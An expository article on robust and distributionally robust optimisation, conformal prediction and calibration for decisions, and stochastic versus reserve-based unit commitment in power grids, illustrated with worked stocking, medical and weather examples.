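In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule, which they called maxmin expected utility, from axioms. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. One condition is that someone who values two options equally considers a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, suppose one bet pays 10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, and another pays 10 if it lands tails. Half of each bet pays 5 for certain. If the chance of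 heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet alone is worth 3 under its least favourable distribution, so the mixture is better. Someone who assigned heads a single probability, and valued money in proportion to its amount, would never prefer the mixture to both bets. The theorem gives no guidance on which distributions to include in the set.

### Scarf's rule

Herbert Scarf began this line of work in 1958 with a newsvendor who knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand. For an order of x and a demand of D, unmet demand is (|D − x| + D − x) / 2, and the average of |D − x| is at most √(σ² + (x − μ)²). *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates the resulting limit:

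average unmet demand ≤ ½ · (√(σ² + (x − μ)²) + μ − x).

Suppose each unit costs c and earns a margin of m when sold. The order with the best guaranteed expected profit is then

x = μ + (σ/2) · (√(m/c) − √(c/m)),

and the guarantee is mμ − σ√(mc), provided that the margin is large enough for ordering to be worthwhile at all.

In the stocking problem, the mean is 135, the standard deviation is about 102.6, the margin is 8 and the cost is 2. Scarf's seller orders 135 + 51.3 × 1.5, or about 212, and can expect at least 670 a day. Under the stated distribution, this order earns 738, only 12 less than the best order.

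No order can guarantee an average of more than 670. As *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) notes, Scarf showed that the worst distribution has just two possible demands. In this example, they are about 84, with probability 0.8, and 340, with probability 0.2. Each unit ordered between those two levels sells one day in five, so it brings in 2 on average, the same as it costs. Every order from 84 to 340 therefore earns an average of 670 under this distribution, and every other order earns less.

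Scarf also found that his orders were very close to those for a roughly normal distribution when the best quantile was between 0.05 and 0.95. In the stocking problem, a seller who assumed normal demand would order 221. But at a quantile of 0.99, the normal order is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while Scarf's is 4.9.

The rule can be too cautious when margins are thin. At a unit cost of 8, Scarf's seller orders nothing, because demand could be zero with probability 0.37 and 213 with probability 0.63, and a unit would then bring in at most 6.3 on average. But a seller who also knew that demand never falls below 50 could order 50 and be sure of earning 100. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) likewise finds that leaving the range of outcomes unrestricted often produces degenerate results.

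The guarantee also fails if the mean is wrong. In the earlier example where demand was lower than forecast, the true mean was 80, and ordering 212 would earn 376 instead of the guaranteed 670. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) extends Scarf's rule to cases where only an interval for the mean and an upper limit on the variance are known. The worst case combines the lowest mean with the highest variance. If the mean could be anything from 80 to 135, the seller orders 157. Compared with ordering 200, this earns 43 less if the forecast is correct and 43 more if demand is lower.

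### Distributions close to the forecast

A planner can guard against every distribution within a certain distance of the forecast or of past data, instead of fixing a mean and variance. Two kinds of distance are common.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one into the other, where each move counts as the amount of probability moved times how far it travels. Moving a probability of 0.1 from a demand of 200 to a demand of 100 adds 10 to the total. The lower-demand distribution is at a distance of 55 from the forecast.

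A divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. One example is the chi-squared distance, Σ (q − p)² / p, where p is an outcome's probability under the forecast and q is its probability under the alternative distribution. The lower-demand distribution is at a chi-squared distance of 0.475 from the forecast.

In the next table, each family is just large enough to include the lower-demand distribution. The Wasserstein and mean-and-variance families also allow demands that are not in the forecast, including zero demand.

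| Family of distributions | Best order | Guaranteed expected profit | Profit if forecast correct | Profit if demand lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 200 | 750 | 750 | 400 |
| Wasserstein distance up to 55 | 200 | 200 | 750 | 400 |
| Chi-squared distance up to 0.475 | 100 | 492 | 650 | 500 |
| Mean from 80 to 135, standard deviation up to 102.6 | 157 | 230 | 707 | 443 |
| Every distribution on 50 to 400 | 50 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

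Using the Wasserstein family lowers the guarantee but doesn't change the chosen order. For a large class of problems, the worst expected cost over such a family is the ordinary expected cost plus the radius times the fastest rate at which cost changes with the uncertain quantity. Here that rate is 10 per unit of demand for any order, so the extra term is the same for every order.

A small divergence family adds a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of profit. The standard deviation is 594 for an order of 200 and 229 for an order of 100, so a large enough family makes the smaller order better. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) show in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that many families work this way, each adding its own measure of how fast expected cost rises as the distribution moves away from the forecast. They recommend choosing the family based on which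 errors would do the most harm.

A Wasserstein family can also include implausible distributions. A distance of 55 is enough to move every demand of 50 or 100 down to zero, which leaves the shop without customers on seven days in ten. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the outcomes into regions and give each its own limit. In the stocking problem, limits of 15 for demands up to 100 and 40 for higher demands add up to the same 55. These limits still allow the lower-demand distribution but exclude the one with no customers on seven days in ten. The best order is then 100, with a guarantee of 300. In Papagoudis and Boskos's simulations, their method led to better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein families, but they leave a finite-sample guarantee for later work.

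### How large should the family be?

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, start with N independent observations and consider the family of all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance, the radius, of the observed data. They choose a radius large enough that the family contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever it does, the true expected cost of every decision is at most its worst-case expected cost over the family. Because this bound covers every decision at once, it holds for the one the planner picks, despite the optimiser's curse.

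The radius depends on log(1/β) / N. Keeping the same radius while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes only about 2.3 times as much data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also show that for many cost functions a computer can find the worst case among these infinitely many distributions by solving an ordinary convex program, often a linear one.

The same argument doesn't work for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another popular measure. If demand can take any value in a range, the true distribution gives zero probability to each exact value in the records, while every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler family around those records gives them positive probability. The family therefore never contains the true distribution. Later research found that such a family can still provide a valid bound on expected cost even without containing the true distribution.

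*Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) guards against a family of distributions made up of every one that a statistical test would not reject given the data. The method has a finite-sample guarantee, and its decisions change less when the data change slightly. Other planners try families of several sizes and keep the one that does best on held-out data. Gotoh and colleagues object that a conventional confidence level such as 95% ignores the costs in the problem, so there is no reason to expect good results from it. They would plot expected cost against sensitivity to errors for families of different sizes and let the planner choose from the curve.

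### Does it beat plain scenario optimisation?

A planner may care more about how well a decision actually performs than about a worst-case guarantee. The natural alternative is plain scenario optimisation, which picks the decision with the best average result over past observations. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that with enough data, guarding against a family of possible distributions gives no better decisions than scenario optimisation. Lam measured the gap between the true expected cost of the chosen decision and that of the best one. Scenario optimisation does at least as well on the average gap, the average squared gap and any other measure that weights large gaps at least as heavily as small ones.

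Suppose the loss from an error is its square, and random variation in the data makes scenario optimisation order 10 too much or 10 too little, with equal probability. The loss is 100 either way. Now suppose a robust method lowers every order by 5. The errors become 5 too much and 15 too little, with losses of 25 and 225. The shift helps by 75 on some samples but hurts by 125 on others, so the average loss rises to 125 and the result is less predictable.

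Lam's theorem requires that expected cost change smoothly with the decision, that the sample be large relative to the number of decisions, and that the family of distributions shrink towards the data as the sample grows. Families based on a mean and variance don't shrink, so Scarf's seller would still order 212 and lose 12 a day with unlimited data.

In *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) independently proved what looks like the opposite of Lam's result. They showed that, except in a special case, some small adjustment always beats scenario optimisation on average when the data are finite. But the adjustment may have to be optimistic, meaning that the planner chooses the decision that is best under the most favourable distribution near the data.

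Their adjustments can help because they also change how much the decision varies from sample to sample. In the example above, suppose lowering every order by 1 also shrinks the random error from 10 to 9.8. Orders are then either 8.8 too high or 10.8 too low, and the average gap is 97. The harm from a shift grows with its square, while the change in random error is roughly proportional to the shift, so a small enough shift in the right direction reduces the average gap.

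Both results can hold because the improvement is tiny. With n observations, the average gap of scenario optimisation is proportional to 1/n, but the improvement from the best adjustment is proportional to 1/n². Lam's theorem compares the parts of the gap proportional to 1/n, so it leaves out this improvement. Lam accepts that an adjustment can lower the average gap this much, but points out that it increases the gap's variability by more.

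Gotoh and colleagues illustrate their result with a product that costs 9 and sells for 10. Demand is usually a little above 250 but falls well below it one day in ten. They generated 5,000 data sets of 30 days each. Scenario optimisation earned an average of 189, every pessimistic plan earned less, and the best optimistic plan earned 193. But for the demand they describe, the best order is 250, which earns about 191, so the figure of 193 must contain some error. The optimistic plan's real gain over scenario optimisation may be smaller than 4.

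The planner also has to estimate the right adjustment from the same data. When Gotoh and colleagues used resampling to do this, they got the direction of the adjustment right 88% of the time with 30 days of data and 49% with 15, which is no better than chance. The optimistic plan was much more sensitive to errors in the distribution. They conclude in their 2026 paper that any improvement in average cost from distributionally robust optimisation is likely to be small, and that its main benefit is lower sensitivity to such errors.

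*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) argues that distributionally robust optimisation is the best way to turn data into decisions. This doesn't contradict Lam either, because the paper's result concerns how often a decision turns out worse than the planner predicted. A planner who must promise someone a budget might reasonably care more about this than about a slightly lower average cost.

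Lam also lists cases outside the theorem where other methods have a real advantage:

- In some stocking problems with few data, methods that assume a family of demand distributions do better than scenario optimisation, as the seller who assumed exponential demand did after ten days.
- When there are many possible factors and only a few matter, a penalty that removes most of them helps, and some Wasserstein families are equivalent to such a penalty.
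- When costs don't change smoothly, a chi-squared family can make the gap shrink faster in certain examples.
- When a firm solves many similar problems at once, it can improve its decisions by pooling their data.

### When to replace a bus engine

Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, measured how wrong a forecast must be before a robust plan is better. They used a well-known economics problem in which a bus fleet manager decides each month whether to maintain a bus or replace its engine. Maintenance costs more as mileage builds up, and future mileage is uncertain. The data are 4,292 monthly records from 37 buses. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the costs above those estimated for the real fleet, because otherwise mileage would have had little effect on the decisions.

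They compared a plan based on the estimated mileage probabilities alone with two robust plans, each based on a Kullback–Leibler family of distributions around the estimates. A confidence level sets the size of each family. At level 0.5, the family is just large enough to contain the true distribution in half of all repeated samples. Level 0 includes only the estimates, and level 1 includes every distribution over the mileage increases seen in the data. The robust plans used levels 0.5 and 0.95, with the equivalent of 55 observations at each mileage reading. A bus gained more than 10,000 miles in 1.2% of months under the estimates and in 2.5% under the worst distribution at level 0.95.

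The robust plans kept old engines longer. At 75,000 miles, they called for maintenance rather than replacement 33% and 43% of the time, compared with 25% for the non-robust plan.

Blesch and Eisenhauer then simulated 1,000 buses with actual mileage drawn from the most costly distribution at various error levels. The trusting plan beat the first robust plan up to an error level of about 0.2, and the more cautious one up to about 0.5. Under the worst distribution at level 0.95, the trusting plan did about 14% worse than predicted.

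An error level of 0.2 is a distance from the estimated probabilities that random sampling alone would exceed in 80% of samples, not a 20% error in the probabilities. With three possible mileage increases, the Kullback–Leibler distance at level ω is proportional to ln(1 / (1 − ω)), so level 0.5 is about three times as far from the estimates as level 0.2, and level 0.95 about 13 times as far. Sampling errors can go in any direction, but the simulation always used the most costly one. The trusting plan would therefore win more often in practice than the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 suggest, unless something systematically pushed mileage in the costly direction.

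A second test, by Blesch and Eisenhauer, supports this. They considered a grid of possible true distributions, drew 100 samples from each, and recorded how plans at different levels performed on average. Trusting the estimates was best if all the distributions were equally likely. A level of 0.1 minimised the maximum regret, and a level of 0.36, well short of full caution, gave the best result under the least favourable distribution. A plan based on a family at level 1 ignores the data, so it performs worse even when the danger could have been identified from the data.

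### When the data come from somewhere else

The guarantees above assume that past observations come from the distribution the planner will face. A coffee retailer launching a new product has no sales records for it, only records for other drinks. The retailer could pool these records into one distribution, which ignores the differences between products, or plan for the worst mixture of the existing products' sales distributions, which can be too cautious.

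Li, Xu and colleagues (*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, 2026) treat each product's demand distribution as a random draw from a larger population of distributions. Their method learns a region that contains most of these distributions, then plans for the worst one in it. They prove that the region contains a new product's distribution with high probability, and report better results than existing methods on coffee sales and investment data, even with few related sources. The proof assumes that the new product comes from the same population as the old ones, so it would not cover a drink unlike anything the retailer has sold before.

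In some problems, the available data describe a different kind of object from the one the decision depends on. During a pandemic, a policymaker may need to know who meets whom but have only data from a social network. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is undefined here because there is no natural distance between a person and an online account. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) instead uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between pairs of points in one dataset with those in the other. Two accounts that are close together online should correspond to two people who are close together in the contact network.

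The alternative is to translate the data into an estimate for the new setting and include every distribution near that estimate. Chen and colleagues construct an example where this fails. A misleading distribution, which omits part of the true one, is slightly closer to the estimate, so any Wasserstein family large enough to include the true distribution also includes the misleading one. A Gromov–Wasserstein family of the right size includes only the true distribution. Their experiments use synthetic data, and the method relies on the two settings having a similar structure. The policymaker would have to judge that similarity without data from the contact network.

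## What can be guaranteed when the forecast comes from a machine-learning model?

A neural network that reads a chest X-ray may give pneumonia a probability of 0.9, but its training doesn't ensure that 90% of patients given that probability have pneumonia. A hospital that wants a guarantee can turn the network's output into a set of diagnoses that contains the true one with a known frequency. It can also correct the probabilities just enough to make them safe for choosing a treatment.

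### Conformal prediction

The method for building such sets is conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which requires a trained model and some past cases that were not used to train it.

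For example, suppose a shop uses a model to forecast daily demand. It takes 99 past days, calculates how far the forecast missed on each, and sorts the errors by size. To build a set that contains the true demand 95% of the time, it uses the 95th smallest error, say 60 units. If tomorrow's forecast is 140, the set runs from 80 to 200.

This works because tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 0.95. In general, with n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the shop uses the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If there are no ties, the set contains the outcome with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With fewer than 19 past days, the rank for 95% coverage is higher than the number of errors, so the set must include every possible demand.

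For diagnoses, the error can be 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis. The set then contains every diagnosis whose probability is high enough.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model makes the sets less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the errors were random noise, the set would be a random selection of answers, large enough to contain the right one as often as promised. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that more accurate models produce smaller sets.

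The main assumption is that past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but demand that grows every month is not, because the next error is more likely to be among the largest. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention two kinds of remedy in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. One gives past cases different weights, using knowledge of how the data have shifted, and the other keeps adjusting the prediction sets in response to recent misses.

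The 95% is also an average over cases. If the shop's sets contain the true demand on every ordinary day but on only half of holidays, and one day in ten is a holiday, the overall rate is still 95%. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual case. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

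### Choosing the best worst case over the set

A prediction set looks like an uncertainty set from robust optimisation, so an obvious rule is to choose the action with the best worst-case result over the set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule suits someone who wants the highest payoff they can count on with probability 1 − α, known in finance as value at risk. If α is below 0.5 and the decision maker knows only the set and its coverage, no other rule gives a better guarantee across all distributions consistent with that coverage.

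They also proved that this kind of decision maker can do as well with a well-chosen set as with the full distribution. To see why, take the best possible rule and the payoff it guarantees in each case. For each case, form the set of all outcomes where the rule's payoff is at least the guaranteed one. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − α, so the set has the required coverage. The rule's action yields at least the guaranteed payoff for every outcome in the set, so the action with the best worst case over the set does too.

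Two sets with the same coverage can give different guarantees. In the stocking problem, a seller who accepts a 30% chance of missing the guarantee could use the set of demands 50 and 100, which has probability 0.7. The order with the highest worst-case profit is then 50, which earns 400. The set of 100, 200 and 400 also has probability 0.7, but it leads to an order of 100 and a worst-case profit of 800. Kiyani and colleagues therefore build the sets from the payoffs as well as the model's probabilities, and adjust the sets on past cases to guarantee the coverage.

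The first test used chest X-rays of patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests, with payoffs from 0 to 10. Maximising the average payoff under corrected probabilities led to no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With prediction sets at α = 0.02, that share fell below 10%, and the average payoff fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations, sets at α = 0.05 reduced recommendations of badly rated films by 75% and the average payoff by 15%.

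The figure of 60% partly reflects the payoffs. Taking no action has a payoff of 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while ordering further tests has payoffs of 4 and 8 respectively. If the patient must be either healthy or have COVID-19, taking no action has the higher average payoff until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. A hospital that finds this unacceptable could lower the payoff for leaving COVID-19 untreated and keep maximising the average payoff.

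An average guarantee can also hide a dangerous treatment. Suppose a hospital gives medicine to 95% of its patients and operates on the other 5%. If the prediction sets always contain the true diagnosis for patients given medicine and never do for those operated on, overall coverage is still 95%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees coverage separately for each action. This is harder because changing the sets also changes which patients receive which treatment.

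On the X-ray data at α = 0.05, the new method was the only one tested that reached the target for every action. Its sets contained 3.37 diagnoses on average, compared with 3.25 under the earlier method, so the stronger guarantee made them only slightly larger. However, there are only four possible diagnoses, so both methods ruled out less than one on average.

### Outcomes outside the set

Value at risk ignores how bad the result is when the guarantee fails. Someone who cares about average loss can't ignore this, because a rare disaster can outweigh everything else. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore add a term for outcomes outside the set. For each action, they calculate

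worst expected loss = inside loss + α · max(0, outside loss − inside loss),

where the inside loss is the action's largest loss over outcomes in the set and the outside loss is its largest loss over all others.

The formula follows from a short calculation. If outcomes outside the set have a total probability of s, the expected loss is at most

(1 − s) · inside loss + s · outside loss.

The coverage guarantee means that s, the probability of an outcome outside the set, is at most α. The worst case is s = α if the loss outside the set is larger than the loss inside it, and s = 0 otherwise. Planning for this worst case is distributionally robust optimisation over all distributions that give the set a probability of at least 1 − α.

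The next table compares two actions at α = 0.05.

| Action | Largest loss inside the set | Largest loss outside | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5,000 | 100 + 0.05 × 4,900 = 345 |
| B | 250 | 400 | 250 + 0.05 × 150 = 257.5 |

A planner who considers only the outcomes inside the set chooses A, while one who uses the corrected rule chooses B. The two actions have equal scores when α is about 0.032. At α = 0.01, A scores 149 and B scores 251.5, so the correction no longer changes the decision.

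Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the payoffs turned into losses. With the original losses, the corrected method had a slightly higher average loss than the method of Kiyani and colleagues but made fewer critical mistakes, where a critical mistake is choosing the worst possible action for a patient's condition. When they multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, the earlier method did much worse as α grew. The corrected method stayed stable, almost eliminated critical mistakes, and had nearly as low an average loss as acting on the model's probabilities.

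Their loss table shows how larger losses can change the decision for a patient whose set contains only "healthy". Further tests lose 6 if the patient is healthy and at most 3 otherwise, so they score 6. Taking no action loses 0 if the patient is healthy and at most 10 otherwise, so it scores 10α, which is far below 6 at any sensible α. With the tenfold losses, taking no action scores 100α, so the corrected rule selects further tests once α exceeds 0.06. A rule based only on the diagnoses in the set would select no action at any α.

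In a simplified driving task, a program detected nearby vehicles and people in road images, and the decision maker chose how to respond. The corrected method matched or beat every alternative on both worst-case and average loss. When Wang and Dobriban applied both rules to the same ordinary prediction sets, the corrected rule did better when α was 0.03 or higher.

The theory behind the corrected rule assumes that the coverage holds in every case, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average, so the rule's guarantee does not apply to each patient. If the sets miss the true outcome 20% of the time for some recognisable kind of patient, action A's worst expected loss for those patients is 1,080 instead of 345. The experiments suggest that the rule still helps.

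These methods also assume that the action does not affect the predicted outcome. That assumption fails when, for example, the action is a treatment that changes whether a patient recovers. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) instead requires the prediction set to cover the outcome of the action chosen using that set.

### Decision calibration

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. It also doesn't show how credible the outcomes outside it are. If the only outcome outside the set in the table had a true probability of 0.001, action A would lose at most about 105 on average. The corrected rule has to allow for a probability of 0.05, so a planner with reliable probabilities can do better than one who follows the rule.

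A forecast is fully calibrated if, whenever it gives a particular list of probabilities, the outcomes occur with those frequencies. Acting as if the forecast were true then gives the highest average payoff of any decision rule based on the forecast alone. But full calibration is impractical when there are many outcomes. With ten outcomes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible forecasts, and a forecaster would have to check each one.

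Decision calibration requires much less. The forecaster groups past cases by the action the forecast recommends, so there are only as many groups as actions. In each group, the average forecast must match the average outcome.

For example, suppose a fruit grower can pay 25 to protect the crop for a night, and an unprotected frost costs 100. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 25%. If the forecast is 10% on half of all nights and 20% on the other half, a grower who follows it never protects the crop. The forecast is decision calibrated if frost occurs on 15% of all nights, even if the frost rates on the two kinds of night are not 10% and 20%.

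Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, studied a cautious decision maker who knows that a forecast is decision calibrated but fears the worst errors that this still allows. They proved that even this person should act as if the forecast were true. The argument has two steps:

- Within each group, the action is the same and the average forecast is right, so following the forecast earns exactly the average payoff that the forecast predicts. The grower loses 15 a night however the frosts fall between the two kinds of night.
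- The forecast might be entirely correct, and in that case no other rule would earn more. Therefore no other rule can guarantee more.

This does not make following the forecast the best possible policy. Suppose frost occurred on 30% of the nights with a 10% forecast and on none of the others. The grower could then protect the crop only on the nights with a 10% forecast and lose an average of just 12.5 a night, but would need records that separate the two kinds of night to discover this. If the forecast were right, the same rule would lose an average of 22.5 a night.

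One forecast can serve many users, as long as it passes the test for each user's groups. The result applies to users who choose from a finite list of actions to maximise their average payoff, so it does not cover the value-at-risk decision maker discussed earlier.

Weaker calibration can justify more caution. If forecasts are known only to be right on average over all cases, the cautious rule ignores the individual forecasts and always acts on the overall average. Standard regression models have an intermediate form of calibration, because training them to minimise squared error usually leaves errors uncorrelated with the forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues derived the cautious rule for this case and compared it with trusting the forecast on two tasks, choosing a staffing level for a bike-sharing scheme and choosing how much to invest in Californian housing.

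| Average payoff | Bikes: trust the forecast | Bikes: cautious rule | Housing: trust the forecast | Housing: cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Outcomes chosen to hurt trust | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Outcomes chosen to hurt caution | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

Caution worsened results by about 2% and 4% on ordinary data and improved them by about 5% and 7% when the outcomes were chosen to make trusting the forecast harmful. Because these outcomes were artificial, the gains show how much protection the rule can give, but are little guide to how often a planner would need it.

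### Weather models on decision tasks

Forecasters usually choose between models by their general accuracy, but a user may care only about a small part of the distribution. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tested whether the more accurate weather model also leads to better decisions. It compared the main physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. For every forecast in 2021, each model produced 50 possible courses of the weather up to 15 days ahead.

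Their simulated users chose the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast. In the frost task, growers decided whether to protect plants that die below a threshold between −4 and 4°C, depending on the crop. In the heat task, authorities decided whether to protect the public from temperatures above a danger threshold, which ranged from 30 to 38°C. In the wind task, power producers promised one of ten levels of output or switched off their turbines, and paid a penalty for any shortfall.

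Raeth and Ludwig measured general accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. They also measured users' actual cost and the cost gap, which is the difference between that cost and the cost the forecast led them to expect. The table compares the machine-learning model with the physics-based one.

| Task | General accuracy | Cost gap | Cost paid |
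|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | similar | from 19% smaller to 15% larger | from 15% lower to 11% higher |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | similar | up to 18% smaller at high thresholds | up to 9% lower at high thresholds |
| Wind, 1 day ahead | slightly worse | smaller at the highest penalty | slightly lower |

The models' ranking by accuracy therefore did not carry over to the decision tasks. In the frost task, the machine-learning model was better for hardy plants and worse for sensitive ones, although the two models had almost the same accuracy score for temperature. In the heat task, it did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. The differences were smallest for wind, perhaps because the producer's choice, like the accuracy score, depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

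The costs are better evidence than the gaps between expected and actual cost. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast separately before averaging, so even a forecast with the correct probabilities can have a large average gap. If the fruit grower correctly expects a 20% chance of frost and leaves the crop unprotected, the expected loss is 20 but the actual loss is 0 or 100, so the gap is 20 or 80 and averages 32.

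The percentages are also the extremes over many combinations of thresholds and costs. Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they could find no published ones. Following common practice, they checked each model against a different record of the 2021 weather, which may account for some of the smaller differences. A grower choosing between the two models would need to rerun the comparison with the temperature that kills their crop and the price they pay to protect it.

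## What do side-by-side comparisons in power systems show?

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, but large power stations can take hours to start. Grid operators therefore use forecasts of demand and wind to decide a day ahead which stations to switch on. This problem is called unit commitment, and researchers have often used it to compare planning methods.

It is a two-stage problem. In the first stage, the operator chooses which stations will run in each hour of the next day. Starting a station costs money, and once started, it usually has to run for several hours and produce at least a minimum output. In the second stage, when the wind and demand are known, the operator adjusts the output of the running stations, starts fast but expensive gas turbines, or discards surplus wind power. The last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers. Models include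 a very high penalty for this, and in *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) it is orders of magnitude higher than the cost of generating the missing power.

### Why a reserve is already a hedge

Operators traditionally plan on a single forecast and keep spare capacity in reserve. *Refinement of Reliability Grid Codes in the Provision of Ancillary Services* (2026) describes the best-known rule, N-1, under which the reserve must always cover the loss of the largest generator.

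A plan with a reserve is much better than one that treats the forecast as certain. An operator can find a good reserve by trial and error without writing down a distribution, just as the seller in the stocking problem needs only the right single number to place the best order.

A fixed reserve works less well when some days are more uncertain than others. Suppose each megawatt of reserve costs 2 and each megawatt of shortfall costs 10. Half of all days have little wind, and the power needed from other stations is equally likely to be 10 MW below the forecast, equal to it or 10 MW above it. The other days are windy, and the errors are 40 MW instead of 10.

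| Reserve | Cost on a calm day | Cost on a windy day | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 133 | 83 |
| 10 MW every day (the best fixed reserve) | 20 | 120 | 70 |
| 10 MW on calm days, 40 MW on windy days | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The operator could also get the average cost down to 50 without stochastic programming, by holding a reserve that grows with the forecast wind. A fair comparison should therefore give the single-forecast planner a sensible reserve rule.

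### Two years on a model of the British system

*The Value of Stochastic Programming in Day-Ahead and Intra-day Generation Unit Commitment* (Schulze and McKinnon, 2016) makes such a comparison for the British power system as National Grid expected it to look in 2020, with wind making up 30% of installed capacity. The model has 17 areas with limited transmission between them and treats only wind as uncertain. It includes pumped storage, which uses spare power to pump water uphill and generates power later by letting it flow down.

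For each day in two years of wind data, they chose which slow-starting stations to run, using a forecast made eight hours before the schedule began. They then calculated the cheapest way to operate the system with the wind that actually blew, and started the next day from the state the system ended in. Each megawatt-hour of load shedding cost about $27,100, around 200 times the average cost of supplying a megawatt-hour.

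The single-forecast planner kept a reserve equal to the largest generator's capacity plus a percentage of the forecast wind. Schulze and McKinnon tried percentages from 0 to 50 and used the one with the lowest cost over the two years. For day-ahead planning this was 30%, which gave an average reserve of about 3 GW. The stochastic planner minimised the average cost over 12 wind scenarios.

Stochastic planning saved about $300,000 a day (roughly $110 million a year), or 0.3% of generation costs. The saving fell to about 0.1% when the operator could revise the schedule every three or six hours, because newer forecasts have smaller errors. A real operator would have to choose the reserve percentage in advance, so the saving in practice might be larger. But costs changed little when the percentage was close to the best one, so a roughly right choice would add little to costs.

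Part of the advantage came from where the stochastic plan kept its spare capacity. The reserve rule set only a national total, so some of the reserve could end up behind a congested transmission line, unable to reach the area that was short of power. The scenarios included the wind in each region, so the stochastic plan could keep capacity where it was likely to be needed. The stochastic plan never shed load, while the single-forecast plans did if their reserve was too small.

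Storage reduced the benefit of stochastic planning. With updates every three hours, the saving was 0.11% in the standard model, 0.14% without any pumped storage and 0.06% with two extra storage schemes.

The scenarios had to match the real forecast errors. Wind forecasts are more accurate when they predict little wind, but the method that Schulze and McKinnon started from gave scenarios the same spread at every wind level. As a result, the stochastic planner switched on too many power stations on calm days. Correcting the spread saved about $100,000 a day, and without the correction stochastic planning had no advantage over the best reserve rule. Schulze and McKinnon don't break this result down by type of schedule, but a loss of that size would cancel the whole saving from within-day planning and only a third of the saving from day-ahead planning. The number of scenarios mattered far less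 than their spread. Using 20 instead of 12 changed costs by less than 0.01%.

Schulze and McKinnon had no historical wind forecasts, so they constructed them, partly by blending past weather patterns with the actual wind. This is a weakness of the study because real forecast errors may be harder to describe with scenarios.

### The Irish study and the solver's error

An earlier study, *Unit Commitment for Systems With Significant Wind Penetration* (Tuohy, Meibom and colleagues, 2009), simulated a year on a possible Irish system for 2020, with wind supplying about 34% of the energy. Its single-forecast planner also kept a reserve for forecast errors. Stochastic planning saved about 0.25% compared with the single-forecast planner when both updated their schedules every hour, and 0.9% when both updated every three hours.

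However, the model treated wind and demand as known perfectly until the next update. Updating every three hours therefore gave the planner three hours of perfect forecasts, compared with one hour when updating hourly. Schulze and McKinnon point out that this makes plans look better as the interval gets longer. The cost of the single-forecast plan barely changed with the interval, so most of the difference between 0.25% and 0.9% comes from changes in the cost of the stochastic plan. The hourly figure of 0.25% depends least on perfect forecasts. Tuohy and colleagues acknowledged the assumption and warned against concluding that updating every three hours is better than updating hourly.

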